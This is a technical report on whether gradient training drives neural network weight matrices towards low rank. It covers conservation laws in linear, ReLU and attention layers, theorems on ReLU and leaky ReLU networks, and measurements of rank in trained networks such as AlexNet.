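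The ReLU layers can behave quite differently from the linear layers. In the two-neuron example, we can insert a linear layer before the output and initialize it as a rank-one matrix that treats both neurons alike and is balanced with its neighbours. This layer then stays rank one throughout training, while the first layer's stable rank stays at 1.67. The learned function needs both neurons, which cannot be inferred from the linear layer's rank.

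Theorem 2 also allows linear residual blocks, which compute $UYx+Zx$ with three trainable matrices. The layer before the block feeds $Y$ and $Z$, so the conservation law relates it to $Y$ stacked on top of $Z$. The layer after the block receives its input from $U$ and $Z$, so the law relates it to $U$ and $Z$ placed side by side. These two combined matrices can have different largest singular values, and Le and Jegelka allow for a factor of 8 between the squares of those values.

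If the norms diverge, a layer with $N$ such blocks between it and the last layer has a stable rank of at most $8^N$ in the limit. One block gives a bound of 8, which means an alignment ratio of at least 0.35. Two blocks give a bound of 64, which doesn't constrain a layer with 64 or fewer neurons.

A more direct estimate reduces the factor from 8 to 2. Since the matrix law holds between $Y$ and $U$, there is a constant $C$, fixed by the starting weights, such that

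$$\left\|\begin{pmatrix}Y\\Z\end{pmatrix}\right\|_2^2\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(\|Y\|_2^2+\|Z\|_2^2\right)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(\|U\|_2^2+\|Z\|_2^2-C\right)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left\|\begin{pmatrix}U&Z\end{pmatrix}\right\|_2^2-\tfrac C2.$$

The stable rank is then at most 2 with one block and at most 4 with two. The bound of 2 can be interpreted as counting the block's two routes, one through $Y$ and $U$ and one through $Z$, each of which can carry its own direction.

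The bound for linear convolutional layers is much weaker. For the last convolution, the factor is the larger dimension of the layer that follows. If the convolution has 64 output channels on a 4 × 4 grid and feeds a fully connected layer, that layer has 1,024 inputs, so the theorem allows a stable rank of at least 1,024. But a matrix of the convolution's weights with one row per output channel has rank at most 64, so the bound doesn't restrict it further.

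Le and Jegelka suggest that these weaker bounds explain why a layer's alignment ratio settled below 1 in Ji and Telgarsky's AlexNet run. But AlexNet has ReLUs between its last layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

### When the assumptions hold

The rank-one limit requires the norms of the linear layers to diverge. For homogeneous networks with the exponential or logistic loss, this divergence follows from Lyu and Li's theorem once the summed loss is below $\ell(0)$, and Ji and Telgarsky's 2020 theorem shows that the weights also converge in direction. Le and Jegelka combine these results with their own theorem in a corollary for fully connected ReLU networks that end in linear layers. Their corollary requires the average loss to start below $\ell(0)$, but the results they cite require the summed loss to be below $\ell(0)$. With 1,000 examples, the average loss would therefore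 have to be below $\ell(0)/1{,}000$.

Deep linear networks reach such a loss by themselves on separable data, but a ReLU network may not. For instance, if every neuron is inactive on some example, the network outputs zero and no weight receives a gradient from that example.

For many networks with biases or skip connections, the divergence of the weights follows instead from the theory of Cai and colleagues. Under the squared loss, the weights usually stop growing, so only the bound with $D$ still applies.

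Stable signs are harder to guarantee, because convergence in direction doesn't rule out zeros in the limit, which can easily arise. For example, weights attached to a pixel that is black in every training image receive no gradient, so they keep their starting values and become negligible relative to the growing norm. The same happens to the weights of a neuron that is inactive on every example. The signs are stable in both cases because the weights don't change, but convergence in direction doesn't prove it.

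For fully connected linear layers, however, the assumption seems unnecessary. The symmetry behind the linear identity holds regardless of what comes before these layers, so their gradients satisfy the identity wherever the loss is differentiable. At a kink, gradient flow follows an average of limits of nearby gradients, which also satisfies the identity. Du and colleagues' version of the matrix law also has no condition on signs.

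The more serious restriction is on the type of layer. Most networks have a nonlinearity after every layer except the last, so the theorem covers only that last layer, which has rank one from the start. The survey *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (2025) describes the theory of how low rank emerges in training as almost entirely limited to deep linear networks.

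### Are there other conserved quantities?

*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) showed that two-layer ReLU networks whose neurons switch on at different boundaries have no further conservation law, holding for every data set and every initialization, that could restore the argument. Any quantity that gradient flow conserves in all these cases is locally a function of the per-neuron conserved quantities. Its gradient must be perpendicular to every direction in which any data set could push the weights, which limits how many independent conserved quantities can exist.

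*Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) extended this to ReLU networks of any depth, for the laws that follow from the networks' path products. Other laws can still hold, but only for particular data. Le and Jegelka's law for neurons with the same activation pattern is one of these, since a new example could activate one neuron but not another.

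Researchers have since made similar lists for the components of transformers, the networks behind current language models. The table gives the number of independent conserved quantities for each pair of weight matrices when the dimension they share is 128.

| Pair of weight matrices | What gradient flow conserves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | a whole symmetric matrix | 8,256 |
| Layers with ReLU between them | one number per neuron | 128 |
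| Layers with GELU or SiLU between them | nothing | 0 |
| Value and output matrices of a SwiGLU layer | one number per neuron | 128 |
| Query and key matrices of an attention head | a whole symmetric matrix | 8,256 |
| The same with rotary position encoding | one number per pair of columns | 64 |
| Value and output matrices of an attention head | a whole symmetric matrix | 8,256 |

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) give the results for GELU, SiLU, SwiGLU and rotary encoding in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*. GELU and SiLU are smooth functions similar to ReLU, but they are not homogeneous, so multiplying the input by a positive factor doesn't generally multiply the output by the same factor, and even the per-neuron law disappears. A SwiGLU layer multiplies each neuron's value by a separately computed gate. Because the output is proportional to the value, one law per neuron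 survives, but there is none for the gate's weights.

The full matrix law still holds for attention because attention multiplies the query matrix directly by the key matrix, and the value matrix directly by the output matrix. Rotary encoding inserts a position-dependent rotation between the query and key matrices, so most of the law no longer holds for that pair.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré proved that the list of conservation laws is complete for a single attention head but left the case of several heads open. Tran and colleagues later presented a proof for that case. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) say in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that this proof doesn't show that every other law is locally a function of the known ones. They gave their own proof, which also covers grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix.

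Even the full law does not force attention matrices towards rank one, because neither matrix in a pair is a single row. The same holds for linear networks with several outputs.

Skip connections limit which layers the conservation laws can link. The laws within a residual block are the same as without the skip connection. *Transformative or Conservative?* shows that in convolutional ReLU networks with filters as wide as the input, gradient flow conserves nothing that depends only on the two matrices on either side of a skip connection that copies its input. Le and Jegelka's law between residual blocks requires the skip connection to have a trainable matrix $Z$, and most residual networks have no such matrix.

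### Laws that hold only approximately

All these laws are exact only for gradient flow. For stochastic gradient descent, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré bound the expected drift by a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes, if the gradients stay bounded on average. Halving a constant step size and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound. Tran and colleagues trained vision transformers and language models with the Qwen-3 architecture, and the drift grew with the step size and the number of steps roughly as this bound predicts. In a longer language-model run by Nguyen and Montúfar, the laws became less accurate for some groups of weights.

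Gradient descent systematically breaks the conservation laws when its steps are large enough to make the weights oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) models the average path of the oscillating weights with a differential equation. The equation has an extra term for the curvature that the oscillations encounter, and this term can change the per-neuron quantities of a two-layer ReLU network. In the paper's smallest example, which has two scalar weights, the term shrinks the imbalance while the weights oscillate. Once the oscillations end, the imbalance stays at a value that is generally not zero.

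The choice of optimizer matters even when the steps are tiny. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré examined a simplified version of Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In numerical calculations, they found no conserved quantities for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except in a linear network with a single weight in each layer.

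## Do ReLU networks end training with low-rank weights?

The linear proof fails for ReLU networks because they lack the full matrix conservation law, but they might still reach low-rank weights for other reasons. Researchers have proved results both for and against this. The clearest negative result concerns a network with only two neurons and two training examples.

### Two points that lead to rank two

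In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) studied a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, trained with the squared loss. The training inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unit vectors between 90° and 180° apart, and their targets are linearly independent unit vectors. The second weight matrix must have rank two to produce both targets, so only the rank of the first matrix, $W$, is in question. Its rows $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the incoming weights of the two neurons.

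A rank-one $W$ can fit the data perfectly. For example, if the inputs point in the directions $(1,0.99)$ and $(-1,0.99)$ and $W$ has rows $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, each neuron is active on exactly one input, so the outgoing weights can be chosen to fit each target separately.

Gradient flow from a small initialization does not find this solution. If it reaches zero loss, $W$ has rank two. For these inputs, the initialization is small enough if every neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have length below ½.

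The proof is geometric. Suppose training ended at zero loss with a rank-one $W$. If the two rows pointed in the same direction, the neurons' outputs would be proportional and could not fit two independent targets. The rows would therefore have to point in opposite directions, with one neuron active only on $x_1$ and the other only on $x_2$.

While a neuron is active only on $x_1$, its row of incoming weights can move only along $x_1$. The row must also become fairly long, because the neuron has to produce a target of length 1 and gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights, so neither can stay short. The row therefore ends up leaning towards the bisector of the two inputs, and so does the other neuron's row. (This also holds for a neuron that starts active on both inputs and later switches off on one.) Two vectors that lean towards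 the same bisector cannot be opposite, which contradicts the assumption.

A matrix of rank two can still be very close to rank one, so Timor and colleagues proved a quantitative version. In this version the outgoing weights start at zero, and the incoming weights are short enough and point in random directions. If the inputs are an angle $\theta$ apart, then with probability at least

$$2\left(\frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right)^2$$

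the network reaches zero loss with two rows of comparable length that are far from parallel. The fraction $\theta/2\pi$ is the chance that a random direction is active on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$. For the inputs above, $\theta$ is 90.6° and the guaranteed probability is about 0.13. The bounds on the rows then imply a stable rank of at least 1.14, where the largest possible value is 2.

They also trained this network 288 times, starting from weight vectors of length $10^{-4}$. In 79 runs the loss became negligible, and all 79 ended at rank two, with stable ranks well above 1. All 288 runs started with small random outgoing weights instead of zeros, so the 27% success rate is not a test of the bound of 0.13.

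Many of the other runs could not fit the data. About a quarter of all starting directions leave a neuron inactive on both inputs, so its weights never change. If either neuron starts this way, the other cannot produce two independent targets alone. With two neurons, about 43% of random starts fail for this reason.

The example is strongest for nearly perpendicular inputs. If each row ends parallel to its own input and the rows have equal lengths, the stable rank is $2/(1+|\cos\theta|)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. This is 1.98 for the inputs in the experiment, but only 1.03 for inputs 160° apart. The theorem shows that gradient flow does not generally find the lowest-rank ReLU network that fits the data, but it does not rule out large reductions in rank in wider or deeper networks.

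### Deep networks with the smallest weights

The positive theorems of Timor and colleagues concern deep networks. Suppose that a ReLU network with $k$ layers fits the data and that each layer has Frobenius norm at most $B$. Now take a network with $k'>k$ layers that is at least as wide, and choose the weights with the smallest total squared norm among all those that fit the data. If the targets are non-negative, and some input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1, then

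$$\frac1{k'}\sum_{i=1}^{k'}\frac{\|W_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_F}\ \ge\ B^{-k/k'}.$$

The average alignment ratio therefore approaches 1 as the depth grows, whatever the width. For two-class problems, they proved a weaker bound for the network with the largest margin:

$$\frac1{k'}\sum_{i=1}^{k'}\frac{\|W_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_F}\ \ge\ \frac1{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{\sqrt2}{B}\right)^{k/k'}\sqrt{\frac{k'}{k'+1}}.$$

The table gives both bounds for data that a two-layer network can fit with $B=4$.

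| Layers in the deep network | Average alignment ratio at least, regression | Average alignment ratio at least, classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The proof pads the shallow network with extra layers. For a depth of 20, it multiplies each of the two original layers by 0.287 and adds 18 single-neuron layers, each with weight 1.149. The factors cancel, so the network computes the same function, and no layer has a norm above 1.149. In the network with the smallest weights, all layers have equal norms, so those norms cannot exceed 1.149 either. An input of length at most 1 must produce an output of at least 1, so the average spectral norm must be at least 1. The average alignment ratio is therefore at least $1/1.149\approx0.87$.

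Individual layers can differ from the average. The inequality for regression implies that the gaps between the layers' alignment ratios and 1 add up to at most $k\ln B$, which is 2.77 here. A layer with a stable rank of 4 or more has a gap of at least ½, so there can be at most five such layers, however deep the network is. The theorem does not determine where in the network they are.

Classification needs different padding because scores can be negative, and a single ReLU neuron passes on only positive numbers. Each extra layer therefore has two neurons, one for positive scores and one for the absolute value of negative scores. Each extra weight matrix is a multiple of the 2 × 2 identity, which has stable rank 2, so the bound allows a stable rank of 2 at any depth.

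A rank-one matrix could pass on the same scores, but at a higher cost:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}s\\-s\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ReLU then removes the negative entry and leaves $(s,0)$. This matrix has Frobenius norm 2, whereas the identity has norm $\sqrt2$, so a preference for small weights favours the higher-rank matrix in this task.

Both theorems describe global optima, and nobody has shown that gradient flow generally finds these in ReLU networks. With the squared loss, gradient flow has no known tendency towards the smallest weights. With the logistic loss, if the loss goes to zero, the known theory guarantees only a KKT point, which can be far from the optimum, as in the two-neuron example of Vardi and colleagues. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues,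 2026) describes gradient flow as converging to a minimum-norm network, but the theorems it cites don't establish this.

In their own result, they assume rather than prove that a minimum-norm network contains a low-rank layer, and ask how much its predictions change if one training example is replaced. If the signal entering the low-rank layer along its top input direction changes little, so does the network's output. Such stability is a standard way to bound the error on new data. They also construct a case without a low-rank layer in which the early layers are just as stable but the predictions still change by a fixed amount.

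### Leaky ReLU networks on nearly orthogonal data

For some data, being a KKT point is enough to guarantee low-rank weights. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, studied two-layer networks with one output and leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a slope $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. They trained only the first layer and fixed the output weights at $+1/\sqrt m$ for some of the $m$ neurons and $-1/\sqrt m$ for the others.

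The training inputs must be nearly orthogonal. For $n$ inputs of length 1, the inner product of any two can be at most $\gamma^3/(3n)$ in absolute value. Then gradient flow with the logistic or exponential loss converges in direction, from any initialization, to a matrix of rank at most two. Neurons whose output weights have the same sign end up with identical incoming weights. The limit is also the unique global optimum of the margin problem.

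The KKT conditions explain the collapse. They express the incoming weights of neuron $j$, whose output weight is $a_j$, as

$$w_j=a_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,x_i,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the neuron is active on example $i$ and $\gamma$ if it is not. Frei and colleagues show that every $\lambda_i$ is positive. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the sign of $w_j^\top x_i$ depends only on the term for example $i$, so it equals the sign of $a_jy_i$. Every positive neuron is therefore active on exactly the positive examples, and the formula gives all these neurons the same weights. With an ordinary ReLU, $\gamma$ is zero and an inactive neuron's term for an example vanishes, so the argument fails.

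One can work out the stable rank of the limit when the inputs are exactly orthogonal unit vectors and both the classes and the two kinds of neuron are equally large. It is

$$\frac{2(1+\gamma^2)}{(1+\gamma)^2},$$

which is 1.67 for $\gamma=0.1$, 1.11 for $\gamma=0.5$, and 1 in the linear case $\gamma=1$.

Near-orthogonality is hard to satisfy. With 100 examples and $\gamma=0.5$, the inner products must stay below about 0.0004. Random directions meet that bound only in roughly a hundred million dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The theorem's constants may be stricter than necessary, but even without them the dimension must grow roughly as the square of the number of examples.

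The limiting classifier always has a linear decision boundary, which can hurt generalization. Suppose the data form four clusters, centred at $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$, with $\mu_1$ perpendicular to $\mu_2$, and the label depends on which axis a cluster lies on. Every linear classifier then misclassifies half of new examples, but in high enough dimension, gradient flow fits all the training examples and converges to one of these classifiers.

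Frei and colleagues also proved a result for finite training times. In a network with a smoothed leaky ReLU and very small random initial weights, the first step of gradient descent reduces the stable rank from about the smaller of the width and the input dimension to below a constant, and it stays below that constant for the rest of training.

The first step has this effect because, near zero, every neuron has almost the same slope on every example. The update to neuron $j$ is therefore close to $a_j$ times a vector proportional to $\sum_iy_ix_i$, so the whole update is nearly rank-one. The theorem requires initial weights small enough that this first update dominates them.

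The scale of the initial weights also mattered in their test on CIFAR-10, which does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. They trained a two-layer network with 512 ordinary ReLU neurons by stochastic gradient descent. With standard initialization, the stable rank of the first layer never fell below 74 in a million steps. When the initial weights were 50 times smaller, it quickly fell to 3.25 and rose above 10 only once the network began to overfit. The two networks reached almost the same accuracy.

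### What a bounded stable rank means for ReLU

Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, removed the smoothing. They fixed the output weights, assumed nearly orthogonal data, and treated the positive and negative neurons as two separate matrices. With leaky ReLUs and a small random start, the stable rank of each matrix approaches 1, with an error of order $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. With ordinary ReLUs, they proved only that the stable rank stays below a constant. On exactly orthogonal data, it converges to about 2.

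The value of 2 is easy to explain when there are many neurons and examples. On orthogonal data, a positive ReLU neuron learns only from the positive examples on which it was active at the start, about half of all positive examples. Its incoming weights grow towards the sum of those inputs, with roughly equal coefficients. The matrix of coefficients therefore resembles a matrix of random zeros and ones. Its average part has rank one and accounts for about half the squared norm, and random differences between neurons account for the rest.

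These differences are spread over nearly as many channels as there are positive examples, so a stable rank of 2 here does not mean that two channels are enough to approximate the weights well. With 100 positive examples and 1,000 positive neurons, the best rank-two approximation would still miss almost half of the squared norm.

Other theorems bound the number of distinct neuron directions instead of the rank. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) studied regression with very wide two-layer ReLU networks, trained by stochastic gradient descent with added noise and weight decay, in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*. As the noise goes to zero, the neurons' incoming weights and biases settle on finitely many directions, fewer than twice the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs.

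This result needs few assumptions on the data, but a finite number of directions does not guarantee low rank. A hundred different directions can have a rank of up to 100, whereas the two groups of identical neurons in the leaky ReLU theorem give a matrix of rank at most two.

### The escape from a small start

When all the weights are tiny, a network's outputs are close to zero, and the labels alone determine how training begins. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, describe this phase with the function

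$$\mathcal N(\theta)=\sum_i y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output. For the squared and logistic losses, gradient flow initially behaves as if it were maximizing $\mathcal N$. In homogeneous networks of degree above two, the weights stay small while their direction approaches a KKT point of the problem of maximizing $\mathcal N$ over weights of norm one. (From some starts, they shrink almost to zero instead.) For a start of size $\delta$ and degree $L$, this phase lasts for a time proportional to $1/\delta^{L-2}$.

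They also proved that, for any data, this problem has KKT points with aligned, rank-one hidden layers in both ReLU and leaky ReLU networks. In 30 random problems with three-layer ReLU networks, numerically maximizing $\mathcal N$ always produced hidden layers with alignment ratios within $10^{-8}$ of 1. Theory does not yet explain why optimization reaches these KKT points rather than others. The convergence theorem excludes ReLU networks because their gradients jump when a neuron switches on or off.

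*Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* extends the analysis to the next saddle point. Under certain conditions, weights that are negligible when the network leaves the origin remain negligible until it reaches that saddle point. The proof again excludes ReLU networks.

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, treat deep ReLU networks directly. They study the optimal escape direction, along which a small network leaves the origin fastest. In that direction, the share of a layer's squared norm that lies outside its top channel is at most

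$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt\ell-c}$$

for the $\ell$-th layer, where $c$ depends on the data and on the escape speed. Layers far from the input are therefore nearly rank-one.

The reason is similar to the one in the padding argument. The squared norms of the layers have a fixed sum, and a layer that divides its norm among several channels weakens the signal. A fast escape is possible only if the signal weakens little, so most layers must pass it through a single channel. Once the signal lies mostly along one non-negative direction, the best later layers are nearly rank-one too.

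The bound takes effect only at great depth. Even with $c=1$, it allows any rank in the first 81 layers, and some early layers do need a higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight evenly spaced points on a circle and alternating labels. In a three-layer network, the fastest escape with rank-one layers has speed 0.414, but a first layer of rank two allows 0.5. In their experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

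They also trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small initial weights. After it left the first plateau, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in the last three layers. By the end of training, a second large singular value had appeared. They conjecture that ReLU networks pass through a sequence of saddles, as linear networks do, and that the dimension of the narrowest internal representation rises along the way. Their theorems cover only the escape from the first saddle.

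### Low-rank updates with smooth activations

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, studied the changes to the weights instead of the weights themselves. They considered two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, such as GELU, under the squared loss. Each network has $K$ outputs, and only its first layer is trained, starting from a small multiple of a matrix with perpendicular columns of equal length. The inputs are whitened, so their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

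They use the starting weights and the first gradient to identify a $2K$-dimensional space of input directions, then bound how much each step can change the weights outside it. The bound depends on the gradient's smaller singular values and on how far its top $K$ directions have rotated. To estimate the bound's size during training, they add assumptions based on their experiments.

Smoothness matters because a smooth activation function is almost linear near zero, so with small starting weights the first gradient has a rank of about $K$. A ReLU bends at zero, so even when its inputs are very small, different neurons respond to different sets of examples. In the experiments, the weaker channels changed much more in ReLU networks than in smooth ones.

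Low-rank updates alone do not make a weight matrix low-rank. The first layer starts with all its singular values equal, and training barely changes most of them, so its stable rank falls only if the others grow large by comparison.

The updates can still be useful for compression. Xu and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. They restricted a network with 784 units per hidden layer to the 20-dimensional subspaces they had identified, and it reached nearly the same test accuracy as the full network. Its accuracy was much lower with random 20-dimensional subspaces. In deeper networks, the updates also stayed mostly within the predicted subspaces, although less so with the optimizers Adam and Muon.

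### How the assumptions compare

| Result | Loss | Network | Data | Start | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor and colleagues, two points | squared | 2 layers, ReLU | 2 inputs, 90° to 180° apart | small | first layer has rank 2, though 1 is enough |
| Timor and colleagues, deep networks | squared or logistic | deep, ReLU | a shallower network can fit them | not applicable: global optima | low on average |
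| Frei and colleagues, limit | logistic or exponential | 2 layers, leaky ReLU, first trained | nearly orthogonal | any | at most 2 |
| Kou and colleagues | logistic | 2 layers, ReLU, first trained | nearly orthogonal | small, random | stable rank below a constant |
| Bantzis and colleagues | general | deep, ReLU | general | tiny, on the fastest escape | late layers near 1 at first |
| Xu and colleagues | squared | 2 layers, smooth, first trained | whitened | small, equal singular values | updates mostly in a small subspace |

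The choice of loss alone does not determine whether the weights end up low-rank. The two-neuron network from the previous section was trained with the logistic loss, and its first layer kept a stable rank of 1.67. The activation function has a clearer effect. On nearly orthogonal data, leaky ReLU neurons with the same output sign become parallel, while ordinary ReLU neurons can still point in different directions.

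The theorems for deep networks allow fairly general data, but they describe either global optima or the first escape from the origin. The theorems that follow two-layer networks to the end of training mostly rely on special data. Liang and colleagues list examples with orthogonal inputs, symmetric data sets, or labels generated by a single neuron. Most of these theorems also require small or balanced starting weights. None of the theorems discussed here shows that gradient flow, without weight decay, brings a deep ReLU network to low-rank weights on general data.

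## What do measurements on trained nonlinear networks show?

No theorem covers deep ReLU networks on general data, so evidence about them has to come from experiments. In a preliminary experiment in their 2018 paper, Ji and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an image classifier with convolutions, max-pooling and ReLUs, on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent. They tracked the alignment ratios of its last three layers, which are fully connected. The ratios were much larger than the minimum possible for matrices of those shapes, and Ji and Telgarsky concluded that alignment occurs in AlexNet too, "in a reduced form".

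### AlexNet and random matrices

A matrix has the smallest possible alignment ratio only if all its singular values are equal. Those of a random matrix are not, so an untrained layer already exceeds the minimum. If a large $m\times n$ matrix has independent entries with mean zero and equal variance, its alignment ratio is about

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}+\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The table applies this to the three AlexNet layers, with the corresponding stable ranks in brackets.

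| Layer | Smallest possible ratio | Ratio of a random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 4096 | 0.031 (1,024) | 0.047 (455) |
| 4096 × 4096 | 0.016 (4,096) | 0.031 (1,024) |
| 4096 × 10 | 0.316 (10) | 0.332 (9.1) |

In the middle layer, a random matrix has a ratio twice the minimum. A ratio ten times the minimum would be well above that, but the stable rank would still be 41.

Training may leave the last layer's ratio almost unchanged. Under neural collapse, the layer would have nine equal singular values and a ratio of 0.333, close to its value at random initialization. Because this AlexNet has ten outputs, even the linear theory doesn't predict that the ratios approach 1.

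A layer's alignment ratio before training is a better baseline than the minimum possible ratio. But even a large rise above that baseline can come from a single strong channel. Suppose a random 4096 × 4096 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 4, and training adds one channel with a singular value of 4. The alignment ratio rises from 0.03 to 0.71, and the stable rank falls to 2. The other channels hold half the squared Frobenius norm, and the entropy-based effective rank falls only from about 3,300 to 3,100.

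A matrix can also have a large singular value because its weights have a non-zero average. If the average weight in a random 4096 × 4096 matrix is a tenth of the standard deviation, the stable rank is about 96 instead of 1,024. Randomly shuffling a trained matrix's entries tests for this, because it keeps their average but destroys any structure in their arrangement.

Ji and Telgarsky tried two initializations. PyTorch's default gives each of the two large layers a Frobenius norm of about 37. The other, a Gaussian initialization, gave all three layers a norm of 4. They chose equal norms because gradient flow preserves differences between the layers' squared norms. The smaller initialization also makes a low stable rank much easier to reach. If training changed only the top singular value of a large layer, that value would have to reach about 37 for a stable rank of 2 from the default start,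 but only about 4 from the smaller one.

The ratios also don't measure whether neighbouring layers are aligned. To test this, one would compare the top output direction of each layer with the top input direction of the next. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016, so even partial alignment would be easy to detect.

### Weights, updates, gradients and features

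Researchers use "low rank" for at least four different things:

- The weights are the matrices themselves, including what remains of their starting values.
- The updates are the changes in those matrices since training began.
- The gradients are the derivatives of the loss with respect to each matrix at one moment.
- The features are the outputs of a layer on a set of examples, arranged as a matrix.

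The two-layer linear network initialized with $W_1 = I$ and $W_2 = 0$ shows how much these can differ. The table gives the stable rank of each for the first layer, using the same four data points as the rest of the report.

| Training time | Weights | Update since the start | Gradient | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.50 | 1 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 40 | 1.20 | 1 | 1 | 1.050 |
| 19,000 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 | 1.025 |

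The gradients and updates have rank one from the start of training, long before the weights are close to rank one. The 2018 theorem describes the limit of the rescaled weights. On separable data, the weights grow until their starting values are negligible, so the rescaled weights and updates end up the same. If the weights stop growing, they can stay full-rank indefinitely even though the updates are low-rank.

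Features can have low rank because of the data. If all the inputs lie on one line through the origin, a linear layer's outputs have rank one even if its weight matrix is the identity. A nonlinearity can also give the features a higher rank than the weight matrix. For example, a ReLU layer whose rank-one weight matrix has rows $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ maps the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ to perpendicular feature vectors, so the features have rank two.

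### Depth and the rank of features

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) described research on low-rank bias in nonlinear networks as "rather sparse". The main empirical study at that point was *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (2021), by Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, which mostly measured features. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of examples from the features just before the last layer, then measured the effective rank of the resulting matrix. They left out the final exponential in the entropy-based formula, so a value of 2 in their paper corresponds to an effective rank of about 7.4 as defined earlier.

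Depth lowered this rank even before training. Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks with 32 units per layer and gave each network 256 random inputs. The effective rank fell as they increased the depth from one layer to 16, in both linear and ReLU networks.

Multiplying random matrices is enough to produce this effect in linear networks. Huh and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, the effective rank of such a product falls as the number of factors grows. The formula they use for the singular values also gives the exponential form of effective rank and the stable rank as percentages of the width.

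| Random matrices multiplied | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 15% |
| 4 | 50% | 8% |
| 8 | 33% | 4% |
| 16 | 19% | 2% |

The individual matrices don't change, so a deep network can have low-rank features even if none of its weight matrices has unusually low rank. ReLU outputs also tend to point in similar directions because they are never negative. In a very wide random ReLU network without biases, the features of two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one layer, 0.68 after four and 0.83 after eight.

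When Huh and colleagues trained nonlinear networks to zero error on least-squares problems, the rank of the features moved towards the rank of the target function, but deeper networks still ended with lower-rank features than shallower ones. They saw the same trend with several other activation functions, including tanh and GELU.

Initialization alone does not explain the trend. In another experiment, Huh and colleagues started linear networks of all depths with the low-rank distribution of weights that a 32-layer network has at initialization. After training, the shallower networks still tended to have higher-rank features.

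Gradient descent does not seem to be essential either. On least-squares problems with linear networks, the trend appeared with six optimization methods, including Adam, an evolutionary search, and a random search that kept the best of 100,000 draws. Only random search did not reach zero training error. Huh and colleagues conjecture that a larger share of a deep network's possible weights than of a shallow network's gives low-rank features, so any reasonable search is more likely to find them. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, the low rank of the weights comes from the path gradient descent takes.

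Poor optimization may exaggerate the trend in the deepest networks. When Huh and colleagues trained one very deep linear network on a target function of rank 24, the best learning rate they tried still left a training loss of 0.08. A network that underfits a high-rank target may have low-rank features for that reason alone. The same difficulty appeared when they trained ReLU networks with up to about 60 layers on linear functions, and it grew with both the depth and the rank of the target. They attribute the difficulty to the low-rank bias, but acknowledge that a better optimizer might succeed.

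Skip connections weakened the effect. In linear networks that had them, the effective rank stopped falling after about eight layers.

### Rank and accuracy

A bias towards low rank helps if the function to be learned has low rank and hurts if it doesn't. In the least-squares experiments, greater depth reduced the test error for a target of rank 4 and increased it for a target of rank 30.

Huh and colleagues replaced each linear or convolutional layer in image classifiers with several linear layers in a row. This doesn't change which functions the classifiers can represent, because the layers in each row can be multiplied back into one after training. They tested the method on a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

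| Linear layers replacing each original layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original network) | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 | 88.0% | 61.5% |

These gains are much larger than the variation between runs, which was below 0.3 percentage points. However, each figure is the best test accuracy reached at any time during training, so all are biased somewhat upward.

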